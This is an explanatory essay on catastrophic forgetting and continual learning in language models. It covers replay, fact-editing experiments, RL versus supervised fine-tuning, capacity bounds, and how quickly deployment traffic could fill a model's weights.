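Three multiple-choice tests can miss the loss of many rare facts. This was also the study's only experiment with a billion-parameter model, and most of the others used models with at most 46 million parameters. Replay prevents most of the forgetting that ordinary tests detect after one new task, but much less is known about long sequences of tasks.

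### Smaller steps

The learning rate also affects forgetting. Marek and colleagues trained 6-million-parameter models to the same loss on English and then to the same loss on Spanish, using different learning rates. The models forgot less English when the rate was higher during the English training or lower during the Spanish training. Models of the same size that learned equally well forgot different amounts, which is a sign of interference.

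At a tenth of the learning rate, the model needs about ten times as many training steps, and below a certain rate, lowering it further doesn't help. Replay largely removes the need to trade speed for less forgetting. When Marek and colleagues mixed English replay text into the Spanish training, the models could learn at a high rate without the heavy forgetting it otherwise caused, and they reached the target much sooner.

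### Twenty facts, one at a time

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) gave a larger model a much smaller task than learning a language. They taught Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new rank-16 adapter and merged it into the weights before moving on to the next.

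Some models were trained on the same statement of a fact, repeated in two fixed formats. Others were trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with common knowledge. The test questions were new, and some required the model to apply the fact, for instance by working out that a Zorvathine container would melt if filled with liquid nitrogen.

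After training on the twentieth fact, the models trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts, compared with 46% for those trained on varied examples. On a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

A lack of room can't plausibly explain these losses. A sentence of 20 tokens carries about 50 bits at 2.5 bits per token, so twenty facts carry about 1,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model's capacity is

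4 billion × 2 = 8 billion bits

and the facts would take up about one eight-millionth of it. Even if each fact needed a hundred times as much space, all twenty would fit into one eighty-thousandth of the capacity. A model that was already full would have to lose something to store them, but only about as many bits as it gained.

O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether the loss depended on how the model had learned the old fact or on the training that came afterwards. They taught a model one fact and then ten others, and varied the training examples for each part separately. They repeated this for 24 facts with three random seeds. The table gives the model's accuracy on the original fact after it had been taught the other ten.

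| Training for the original fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The wording of the later facts made a difference of about 38 percentage points, while the wording of the original fact made no clear difference. Varied examples pushed out less old knowledge than one repeated sentence did. If the weights had been short of room, the varied examples should have pushed out more, because 24 different texts contain more information.

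The size of the updates may be part of the explanation. O'Neill and colleagues didn't keep it constant, and 24 training steps on one sentence changed the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples. They also tried adding a penalty that pushes each new adapter to respond to different internal signals from the earlier ones. The penalty more than halved the overlap between adapters, which was already small. But accuracy on questions that required applying or combining earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to establish a benefit.

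### Traces of facts the model no longer answers

O'Neill and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to a plain statement of each fact before learning it, right after learning it and at the end. In 54 cases from the repeated-statement runs, a model failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median such case, 69% of the original gain in log-probability remained, which means that most of the bits training had saved in encoding the statement were still saved.

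Of the 327 incorrect answers in these cases, 225 contained material from a fact the model had learned later. The later facts seem to have replaced the earlier ones in the model's answers without erasing everything it had stored about the earlier facts.

This evidence is indirect. The experiment tracked only one sentence per fact, and some of the remaining gain could come from the model assigning higher probability to such invented statements in general. O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that anyone could recover the forgotten facts from the weights.

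After the researchers taught the model twenty facts with varied examples, its average accuracy on 100 unrelated questions had also dropped, from 81.0% to 62.3%. Its accuracy at using new facts that they put in its prompt fell from 83.3% to 73.9%. Storing 1,000 bits shouldn't lower a model's score on general questions by nearly a quarter, so this looks like interference too.

### Fifty edits with little loss

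O'Neill and colleagues trained on each new fact alone. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, used replay among other techniques to teach fifty facts in sequence to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model, and the model lost much less old knowledge.

The method puts the new fact in the model's prompt, and the model writes questions for which the fact might be useful and answers them. Training then teaches the model to reproduce those answers, and the internal states it had at each layer, without the fact in the prompt. Training changes only the feed-forward layers. For replay, the software keeps the questions about earlier facts, but not the original statements of those facts, and has the current model answer the questions again before each update.

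Zhang and colleagues scored how much of the benefit of having each fact in the prompt remained after the fact was removed. A score of 100% means that the training worked as well as reading the fact. One version of the method, which makes small changes to existing weights, averaged 85.8% immediately after each fact and 80.6% after all fifty. Another version, which adds a few neurons for every fact, fell from 91.3% to 88.9%. On tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the models kept 97.2% and 99.8% of their original performance. The best earlier editing method in the comparison finished at 28.5%.

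By the same estimate of 50 bits per fact, fifty facts take up about a ten-millionth of this model's capacity. The version that adds neurons trains 740,000 new parameters per fact, enough to store about 1.5 million bits. The facts don't need that much extra room, so its advantage can't come from the added capacity and more likely comes from keeping the new information in separate parameters. When Zhang and colleagues taught a Qwen2.5 model all fifty facts together, it scored 89 to 91%, so learning them one by one lowered the score only slightly in the version that adds neurons.

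These results show that a model can learn at least fifty facts one after another with little forgetting and without growing. They don't show exactly how much of the improvement over O'Neill and colleagues' results came from replay, because the models, facts and scoring were different and the method changed several things at once.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The training method also matters when models learn whole skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up objects. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from a right-or-wrong reward.

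Reinforcement learning preserved older abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning when both reached the same score on the new task. Under reinforcement learning, the old scores stayed nearly the same as the new one rose. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop in other abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning changing the model's predictions less. It trains on answers the model already tends to give, and they describe each update as a small shift of probability towards the answers that earn a reward. Supervised fine-tuning can instead pull the model towards answers it would almost never have given.

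One experiment used a small network that was shown an image of a digit and had to answer with any digit of the same parity, odd or even. Suppose the original network sees a 4 and gives even digits a total probability of 70%, with only 3% on 0. Reinforcement learning rewards every even answer, so the probabilities of the even digits might all grow in proportion until they total 100%. Encoding the new network's answers using the original network's predictions would then take log₂(1/0.7), or about 0.5, more bits per answer than using its own. Supervised examples that label every even image 0 are just as correct, but for a network that learned to always give that label, the difference would be log₂(1/0.03), or about 5 bits.

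The small network had also learned to recognise pictures of clothes, and Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting on those pictures. The KL divergence from the original network on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models it accounted for 71%.

The researchers then worked out which correct labels were closest to the original network's predictions and used those for supervised fine-tuning. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage doesn't depend on writing fewer bits of new content. The same network also reached the same accuracy on the new task while forgetting very different amounts of the old one. It clearly had room for both tasks, which suggests that the extra forgetting came from interference rather than exhausted capacity.

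Later studies disagree about whether a model forgets less when it trains on its own answers. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares distillation on a student model's own answers with distillation on answers from elsewhere. At the same learning rate, training on the student's own answers caused slightly more forgetting in nearly every comparison. The learning rate mattered more than the source of the answers. With one common form of the training loss, a low rate gave top performance on the new task without reducing earlier abilities. In contrast, O'Neill and colleagues found that models answered 27 to 31% of questions about earlier facts correctly after distillation on their own answers, compared with 13% after distillation on a teacher's answers and 46% after direct training on varied examples.

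The distance a model moves during fine-tuning can't be the only factor in how much it forgets. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a small experiment in which two fine-tuned models moved almost equally far from the original, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other kept 95%. The experiment used a different measure of distance, so it doesn't directly contradict the KL result, though it weakens the idea that one number can predict forgetting.

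It also matters whether researchers measure the change on earlier tasks or on the new one. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL divergence on an earlier task's text limits how much reward a model can lose on that task. The penalty in standard reinforcement learning applies only to the current task, so it doesn't directly control the divergence on earlier ones. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the change on the new task because nobody can list everything a large model learned earlier. With self-generated replay, researchers can estimate the change on old material without such a list.

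Another possible reason for the difference is style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier in which several outputs can be equally correct. Training on supervised examples also teaches the classifier to favour the correct outputs that are more common in those examples, and learning this style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Training with a reward that is equal for all correct outputs doesn't have this effect in the idealised version of the model. The proof covers only single-token outputs, so it only suggests what may happen in a full language model.

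### Claims that some forgetting is unavoidable

Several theoretical papers from 2026 address whether better training could prevent forgetting altogether. *Context Channel Capacity* (Cheng, 2026) proves a limit by counting bits. If the weights hold at most C bits and every task needs at least R bits of its own, they can't retain more than C/R tasks. With 8 billion bits of capacity and 50 bits per fact, the limit is 160 million facts.

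This argument is sound if the tasks are independent, meaning that nothing learned from one helps with another. Real documents are rarely independent in this way. Cheng presents the result as a conflict between perfect memory, learning in sequence and a fixed number of parameters. But the counting doesn't depend on the order of learning, so a model trained on all the tasks at once would face the same limit. The proof doesn't imply that a model below the limit must forget anything.

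Cheng makes the stronger claim that forgetting reaches its maximum, whatever the training method, when a network uses the same weights for every task and nothing adjusts them to the task at hand. Cheng's own experiments contradict this. Cheng classifies both plain training and replay as lacking such an adjustment, but on a series of five handwritten-digit tasks, plain training led to 97.1% forgetting and replay to only 12.5%.

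The proof wrongly drops a "−1" that would have weakened its bound. With the term restored, the bound still puts minimum forgetting for five tasks at about 66% of the maximum, far above what replay achieved. The larger error is assuming that weights suited to one task must fail at the others. One set of weights can handle many tasks. For example, Marek and colleagues' small network learned four kinds of problem in a row and kept them all with replay.

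Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, gives a more useful account of when forgetting is avoidable. The simplest case is a network that turns each input into a fixed list of features, so that training changes only the weights that combine them. Suppose the network has learned task A perfectly and training on task B then changes these weights by Δ. With squared error as the loss, the loss on task A rises by exactly

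½ ΔᵀΣΔ

where Σ is a table of the average products of every pair of features over task A's data. If a feature is always zero in task A, its weight can change by any amount without affecting that task. Forgetting comes only from changes to combinations of features that task A uses.

Some loss is unavoidable if both tasks use the same combination of features but need different weights for it. A similar limit applies to any network. Suppose half the documents in a collection answer a question with "A" and the other half with "B", and nothing else in the text shows which kind of document it is. The best prediction gives each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of one bit per answer. More parameters wouldn't reduce this loss, because the sources contradict each other. If the text does show the source, the model can learn both answers.

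Störk estimated this limit for two open models from the Pythia family, with about 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Adapters learned four kinds of text in sequence, and average forgetting was 0.24 bits per token in the smaller model and 0.58 in the larger. A classifier could tell the four kinds of text apart without error, so they hardly contradicted one another, and contradictions could account for at most 0.007 bits per token of this forgetting.

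Störk concludes that at least 97% of the forgetting was avoidable in principle, but this holds only for an ideal model with unlimited capacity, because the calculation ignores the limits on what an actual adapter can learn. An adapter trained on all four kinds of text at once still did worse than four separate adapters. By a related measure, this gap made up about 60% of the forgetting in the smaller model and 40% in the larger one. Increasing the adapter's rank from 2 to 32 didn't reduce the gap, so it's unlikely to be caused by too few adapter parameters.

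The rest came from learning the texts in sequence. Störk reduced that part by 41% in the smaller model and 34% in the larger. The method checked each update against samples of the earlier texts and removed the component that would have made those texts harder to predict. Störk did only two or three runs of each kind, but the results agree with Marek and colleagues' finding that better training can prevent much of the forgetting.

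Störk's simple network also has a capacity limit. If it has 24 features and each task needs two directions of its own in the space of features, the first 12 tasks fit without loss but exhaust the network's capacity for a thirteenth. This limit assumes that the tasks don't share directions.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) gives upper bounds on forgetting that are lower when updates for old and new tasks point in similar directions. An upper bound is the most forgetting that could occur under the stated assumptions, so it can't show that a model has to forget.

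### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new things without being full, a problem called loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed that networks trained on long series of tasks gradually became worse at learning the next task, even when they were free to forget the previous ones.

Full weights can't explain why networks lose their ability to learn, because a network that doesn't have to keep old knowledge can reuse all its capacity. Dohare and colleagues kept networks learning, without making them larger, by regularly resetting a small fraction of little-used neurons to random starting weights.

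One cause of a network losing its ability to learn is that some ReLU neurons come to output zero for every input. Training then no longer adjusts their weights, so they contribute nothing to new tasks. Störk tested a remedy that keeps each layer's weights from shrinking or stretching signals too much. On 20 successive image tasks, this alone raised average accuracy from about 23% to 26%, and filtering out harmful updates alone raised it to about 30%. Together they raised it to 55.5%. The network had been losing both old knowledge and the ability to learn, and fixing only one did little.

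Protecting old knowledge can make a network look full. Some methods reserve the directions in weight space that earlier tasks used and allow new updates only in the others. The network's internal features drift during training, so these methods may reserve slightly shifted copies of directions they already protect. In one of Störk's simulations, the tasks needed only about four directions, but such a method reserved all 60 available, and the network could learn nothing more. Regularly re-estimating which directions mattered kept 93% of the space free.

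## How fast deployment traffic could fill the weights

A model that kept learning from the text it processed in use would run out of spare capacity after

filling time = spare capacity ÷ (tokens per day × bits kept per token)

Nobody has run a large model this way for long enough to see the result, so the filling time has to be calculated. Companies publish rough token counts, and experiments on small networks give the capacity. The number of bits a model would keep from each token is much less certain.

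### How many tokens companies process

Google's products together processed more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, according to *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026). That is about 105 trillion a day, nearly seven times as many as a year earlier. Google's APIs, which let other companies' software call its models, processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7 billion a year before, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). The newer rate is about 46 trillion tokens a day.

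OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its APIs handled more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 22 trillion a day. a16z's *State of AI* gives an average of 8.6 trillion a day for October 2025. The largest published total is from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Its Doubao models passed 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, up from 120 billion in May 2024 (李, 2026, *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro*).

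Each of these totals covers many models. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) attributes the API traffic to its "first party models", and 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026) links Doubao's growth to video generation as well as coding and agents. A figure of 10 trillion tokens a day for one model is therefore an assumption, equal to a little under half of OpenAI's API traffic in March or about a fifth of Google's in the autumn.

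The totals also overstate how much new text the models receive, partly because an agent usually sends its whole history back to the model at every step. ByteDance charges 1.2 yuan per million tokens for input its servers have recently processed and 6 yuan for new input. Some of the tokens are also the model's own output, and a model that trains on its own unfiltered output learns nothing about the outside world.

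### From two hours to five years

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and reads 10 trillion tokens a day. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for facts, its capacity is 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. The table treats all of this as free, which overstates the available space because pretraining has already filled some, and perhaps most, of a real model's capacity.

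| What the model keeps | Bits per token | Bits per day | Filling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything it couldn't predict | 2.5 | 25 trillion | 2 hours |
| As much as a small model kept from one reading | 0.032 | 320 billion | 6 days |
| The pretraining average of Meta's 8-billion-parameter model | 0.002 | 20 billion | 100 days |
| One bit per rewarded attempt of 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 | 1 billion | 5.5 years |
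| One bit per rewarded attempt of a million tokens | 0.000001 | 10 million | 550 years |

The two-hour figure is an extreme case because it assumes the model memorises every message word for word after reading it once. Ordinary training memorises far less. The 2.5-bit figure is an assumed typical value.

Only the rate of 0.032 bits, which Banaei and colleagues found in a billion-parameter model, directly measures how much a model retains from reading a text once. A model a thousand times larger might retain more, though further training would probably erase some of it.

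The 100-day estimate depends on an average over the 15 trillion tokens of Meta's training text, not on a measured rate of learning. That text came to nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. A trillion-parameter model trained on the same text would have an even share of 0.13 bits per token, and at that rate it would fill up in a day and a half, the time it takes to read another 15 trillion tokens. The figure of 0.002 bits per token also assumes that each parameter stores 3.6 bits. At 2 bits, the rate would halve and the filling time would double. The 0.002 figure is best read as an example of a low rate, which a model could sustain only if it ignored or already knew nearly everything it read.

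The rates for rewarded attempts are upper limits, and the attempt lengths are Ord's assumptions.

The time to fill the weights depends most on the bits kept per token, which differ by a factor of 2.5 million between the top and bottom rows. The only other input with comparable uncertainty is the free share of the capacity, which nobody has measured. If only 1% is free, the 100 days shrink to one day and the 5.5 years to 20 days. The other assumptions matter much less. Using 3.6 bits per parameter instead of 2 would lengthen every fill time by 80%, and sending all of Google's API traffic to one model would shorten it by a factor of 4.6.

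Traffic growth matters mainly for the slower scenarios. If traffic grew 4.5-fold every year, as Google's API traffic recently did, the model that keeps one bit per 10,000 tokens would fill up in about 1.5 years instead of 5.5.

### What happens when the weights are full

After a model reaches its capacity, the training program keeps adjusting the weights to lower the loss on whatever text it receives, but storing more about one text now raises the loss on another. The model therefore stores frequent material at the expense of rare material, as happened with Gu and colleagues' mixtures of biographies and web text, because frequent material contributes more to the average loss.

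In deployment, how often the model practises a fact or skill depends on what users write. Every English message reinforces English grammar, but months may pass before anyone asks about a particular twelfth-century bishop. During those months, many updates can disturb the bishop's dates and none reinforces them. The model would therefore probably lose rare facts and little-used languages first, and standard tests would hardly detect these early losses.

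A full model can still take in new information, but it must lose an equal amount. If a model with a capacity of 2 trillion bits stores 20 billion new bits a day, each bit lasts 100 days on average, which is also how long the model would take to fill from empty. Common patterns would last far longer than that, and details that came up once would disappear much sooner.

Replay can protect chosen material, but it doesn't increase the model's capacity. Once a model is full, a developer can use replay only to choose whether it loses old knowledge or fails to learn new things. Marek and colleagues found this trade-off between English and Spanish. Interference may well do serious damage long before the model is full, as it did when O'Neill and colleagues taught a model just twenty facts.

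### Repeated questions and outdated facts

Ten trillion tokens a day is 10 billion conversations of 1,000 tokens each, and many of them are alike. If a million people ask how to boil an egg, the model learns nearly all it can from the first few conversations and can then easily predict the rest. The number of bits it stores per token should therefore fall as it learns, so a calculation that assumes a constant rate underestimates how long the weights take to fill.

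Personal details overlap much less. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Storing 1,000 bits about each of them in a shared model, or about 300 words at 2.5 bits per token, would take 1.2 trillion bits, which is 60% of the capacity assumed here. Storing 3,000 words per user would take six times the assumed capacity. A single model of this size could hold a short note about every user but not a detailed record.

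New information can also replace old. If a company changes a random four-digit door code every day, each code carries 13.3 bits. A model can store the current code by reusing the same 13.3 bits indefinitely, but keeping every past code as well takes about 4,850 more bits each year. News works similarly, except that people often want the history too, such as who held an office previously.

Training may not replace facts so cleanly. O'Neill and colleagues found that facts left traces even after later ones had replaced them in the model's answers, so an outdated fact may keep taking up space after the model stops using it.

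### One shared model or an adapter for each user

A company could instead train a separate adapter for each user and leave the shared model frozen. A rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model holds about 80 million bits, by Tan and colleagues' estimate. If 1.2 billion people shared the 10 trillion daily tokens equally, each would produce about 8,300 tokens a day, containing at most 21,000 bits to store. An adapter that stored all of them would take more than ten years to fill, while the shared model would fill in two hours if it stored everyone's traffic.

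The difference comes from the total number of parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, each adapter is an 80-megabyte file, and 1.2 billion of them would occupy 96 petabytes. Together they could hold 48,000 times as much information as the trillion-parameter model.

The heaviest users, however, process far more than the average. Pichai mentions that top companies process about a trillion tokens a day. At 0.002 bits per token, that traffic would fill an 80-million-bit adapter in an hour, so such a company would need a far larger adapter or have to be selective about what it stored.

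Separate adapters also keep one customer's secrets out of another's answers, which is hard to guarantee when all customers train the same weights. But if a programmer corrects a mistake about a software library, only that programmer's adapter improves, and a thousand others may have to store the same lesson. A company could occasionally train general lessons into the shared model and keep personal details in adapters. Replacing the shared model would still mean retraining every adapter from saved text.

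### Choosing what to write

The quickest way to lengthen the filling time is to train on fewer tokens. If a filter selects one token in a thousand and the model stores the full 2.5 bits for each selected token, the average is 0.0025 bits per token of traffic, and the filling time rises from two hours to 80 days.

Choosing the right information to store is harder than limiting the amount. A filter can favor surprising text, since the model learns little from text it already predicts. Google's Titans design uses a version of this, in which the memory module changes more when the input is more surprising and older content gradually decays. But a random password is more surprising than a useful explanation, so selecting for surprise alone would fill the weights with noise. A filter also needs some sign that the information will be useful again, such as repeated requests for it or a correction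 from a user.

Testing what a model already knows before training can help identify training that would add little, and the test takes little compute and uses no capacity. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) taught a model eight Python libraries one at a time. Accuracy rose by 10.7 points wherever the model had started below 28%, but by only 2.7 points on the one library where it had started higher, at 31.1%. The training loss fell normally on that library too, so a falling loss doesn't prove that the model has gained useful knowledge. Because only one library started above 28%, these results don't establish an exact cut-off.

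### Pools of adapters and sparse memory layers

A pool of adapters separates knowledge by topic instead of by user. In *Route, Reuse, Repurpose* (2026), the CaLLM system converts each input into a vector and sends it to the adapter whose typical vector is closest. It creates a new adapter when an input is unlike any it has seen, and once the pool is full, it reuses the least-used adapter for the new topic. CaLLM outperformed the methods it was compared with overall on a shift between domains and on a long stream of dialogue, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks.

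The pool's size limits how much it can hold. A thousand adapters of 80 million bits each would hold 80 billion bits, only 4% of the capacity of the trillion-parameter model. The system forgets by discarding the least-used topic all at once, and an operator can know which one it was. This is easier to manage than slow damage across the whole network, although a rarely used topic, such as emergency instructions, may still be important.

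Sparse memory layers make the division much finer. Jessy Lin and colleagues, in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), used a model with a lookup table of about a million slots in place of one feed-forward layer. For each token, the model finds the few slots whose keys best match its internal state and adds their contents to its calculation. Training on new text changes only the slots that the model uses heavily for that text and seldom for ordinary pretraining text. Search engines use a similar method to find the words most specific to a document.

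After the model learned new facts, its score on Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge, fell by 11%. Full fine-tuning that taught it the new facts equally well lowered the score by 89%, and a LoRA adapter lowered it by 71%. This is strong evidence that choosing which weights to change can prevent much of the interference, but it doesn't remove the capacity limit. If each of a million slots holds 1,000 numbers, the table can store about 2 billion bits at the usual 2 bits per number. Once most slots are in regular use, new facts have to share them with old ones.

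### Writing within the rounding slack

When a model's weights are rounded to 4 bits, every value within a certain interval gets the same code. CellFill, a method from Liu and colleagues, trains an update that can move each weight only within its interval, so rounding the updated weights gives back exactly the original 4-bit file.

The method is meant to let a model learn without losing the link to the version that evaluators tested. A company can store the update as a separate file and remove it at any time. The updated model behaves differently, as Liu and colleagues stress, so the old test results don't automatically apply to it. The method is also still subject to the counting bound, because the running model needs more than 4 bits per weight to represent positions inside the intervals.

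On published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma models, CellFill taught the models 83 to 99% of a collection of real facts. With up to 10,000 facts, the updates used only about 1% of the available space, so training rather than space limited how much the models learned. Over a long series of updates, however, each task left a smaller share of the space for the next. In one set of experiments, this limited the total an unbroken series could ever write to between 2.3 and 3.4 times what the first task wrote. The limit isn't universal, because later tasks on one published model used the remaining space more efficiently.

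Rounding the updated weights to a new 4-bit file restores the room, but each renewal lowered average accuracy on four general tests by about 0.8 points. Liu and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model six tasks, using replay and renewing the file after every second task. In two runs, replay preserved at least 92.8% of what the model had first learned about each earlier task, but the model's score on a newly taught task fell from 0.76 to 0.38 in one run and from 0.82 to 0.45 in the other. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, also fell by 13.7 points over a full series of tasks.

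### Retraining a larger model

A company can also save the new text and periodically train a new model on old and new material together. Training on everything together avoids the damage caused by learning it in sequence, and the new model can be made larger to give it more capacity. Liu and colleagues tested joint and sequential training on 3,000 facts. A model trained on all the facts at once recalled 61.2% of them, and one trained in sequence with replay recalled 31.0%. Without replay, sequential training led to about a fifth as many facts being recalled as training on them all at once.

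At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs another trillion parameters to store another 2 trillion bits. If it kept 0.002 bits per token, it would have to grow by about 3.7 trillion parameters a year to avoid losing anything. If it kept one bit per 10,000-token attempt, it would have to grow by 180 billion parameters a year.

A model that learns in deployment has to last only until its successor arrives, which is often soon. Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, and Gemini 3.6 Flash followed in July (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). If each version started with enough spare capacity for a few months of traffic, its weights would never fill up. But companies don't train every version from scratch, and a successor keeps what the old model learned only if its training data include the text the old model learned from, which users may have asked the company to delete.

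### Is memory outside the weights enough?

The traffic is easy to store outside the weights. At 2.5 bits per token, a day's 10 trillion tokens compress to about 3 terabytes, which fits on one hard disk. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can keep improving by using an external store while its base model stays unchanged. People can correct or delete individual records, and the records, unlike an adapter, remain usable when the model is replaced.

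One worker may need only a modest number of tokens. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a person reads and thinks through about 100,000 tokens on a working day, or roughly 36 million a year. That is about 90 million bits, slightly more than the rank-16 adapter could hold. A context window 36 times as long as today's common limit of a million tokens could hold the whole year. Recording the work as screenshots takes far more tokens. At two images a second and 250 tokens per image, a million tokens cover half an hour, and eight months of recording takes 10 billion.

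Current models also seem to use new facts better from their context than from their weights. O'Neill and colleagues' model did much better on new facts in its prompt than on facts it had learned in its weights, though the two sets of questions differed. The gap between training and prompting was much smaller in Zhang and colleagues' work.

Knowledge stored outside the weights can also be forgotten. As a store grows, an old record may drop so far down the search results that the model never reads it, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls "functional forgetting". Outdated and contradictory records also accumulate, and retrieving the wrong one can make an answer worse than retrieving none. A huge context window removes the need to search, but the model can still get confused. Epoch AI notes that models running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes went off course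 and lost large sums long before their context was full.

Another objection is that the model has to process the notes every time it uses them, whereas knowledge in the weights adds nothing to the length of a prompt. If a model reread a worker's 36 million tokens for each of 100 requests a day, it would process 3.6 billion tokens daily for that person. Reusing earlier computation would reduce this considerably, but long contexts remain expensive. Because of the cost, Google DeepMind did not release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window.

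The strongest argument for learning in the weights is that much of skill is hard to write down. An experienced editor or mechanic knows many things that are difficult to put into notes, and a summary of their past work may leave out exactly what made it good. Training can change how a model interprets a problem, while notes can only supply material for the abilities it already has. It is unclear how much this matters, because models can learn surprisingly complex patterns from examples in their context. Epoch AI suggests that models could preserve much of this practical knowledge if they had much longer contexts and used idle time to organise what was in them.

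Customer records and yesterday's prices contain many unpredictable bits, and a database stores them more efficiently and accurately than a neural network does. A general skill can take very few bits, as in the maths training that adjusted only 196 numbers. A company that kept records in a database and trained mainly skills into the weights would therefore use up capacity slowly, but it would still have to prevent each update from damaging what the model had already learned.
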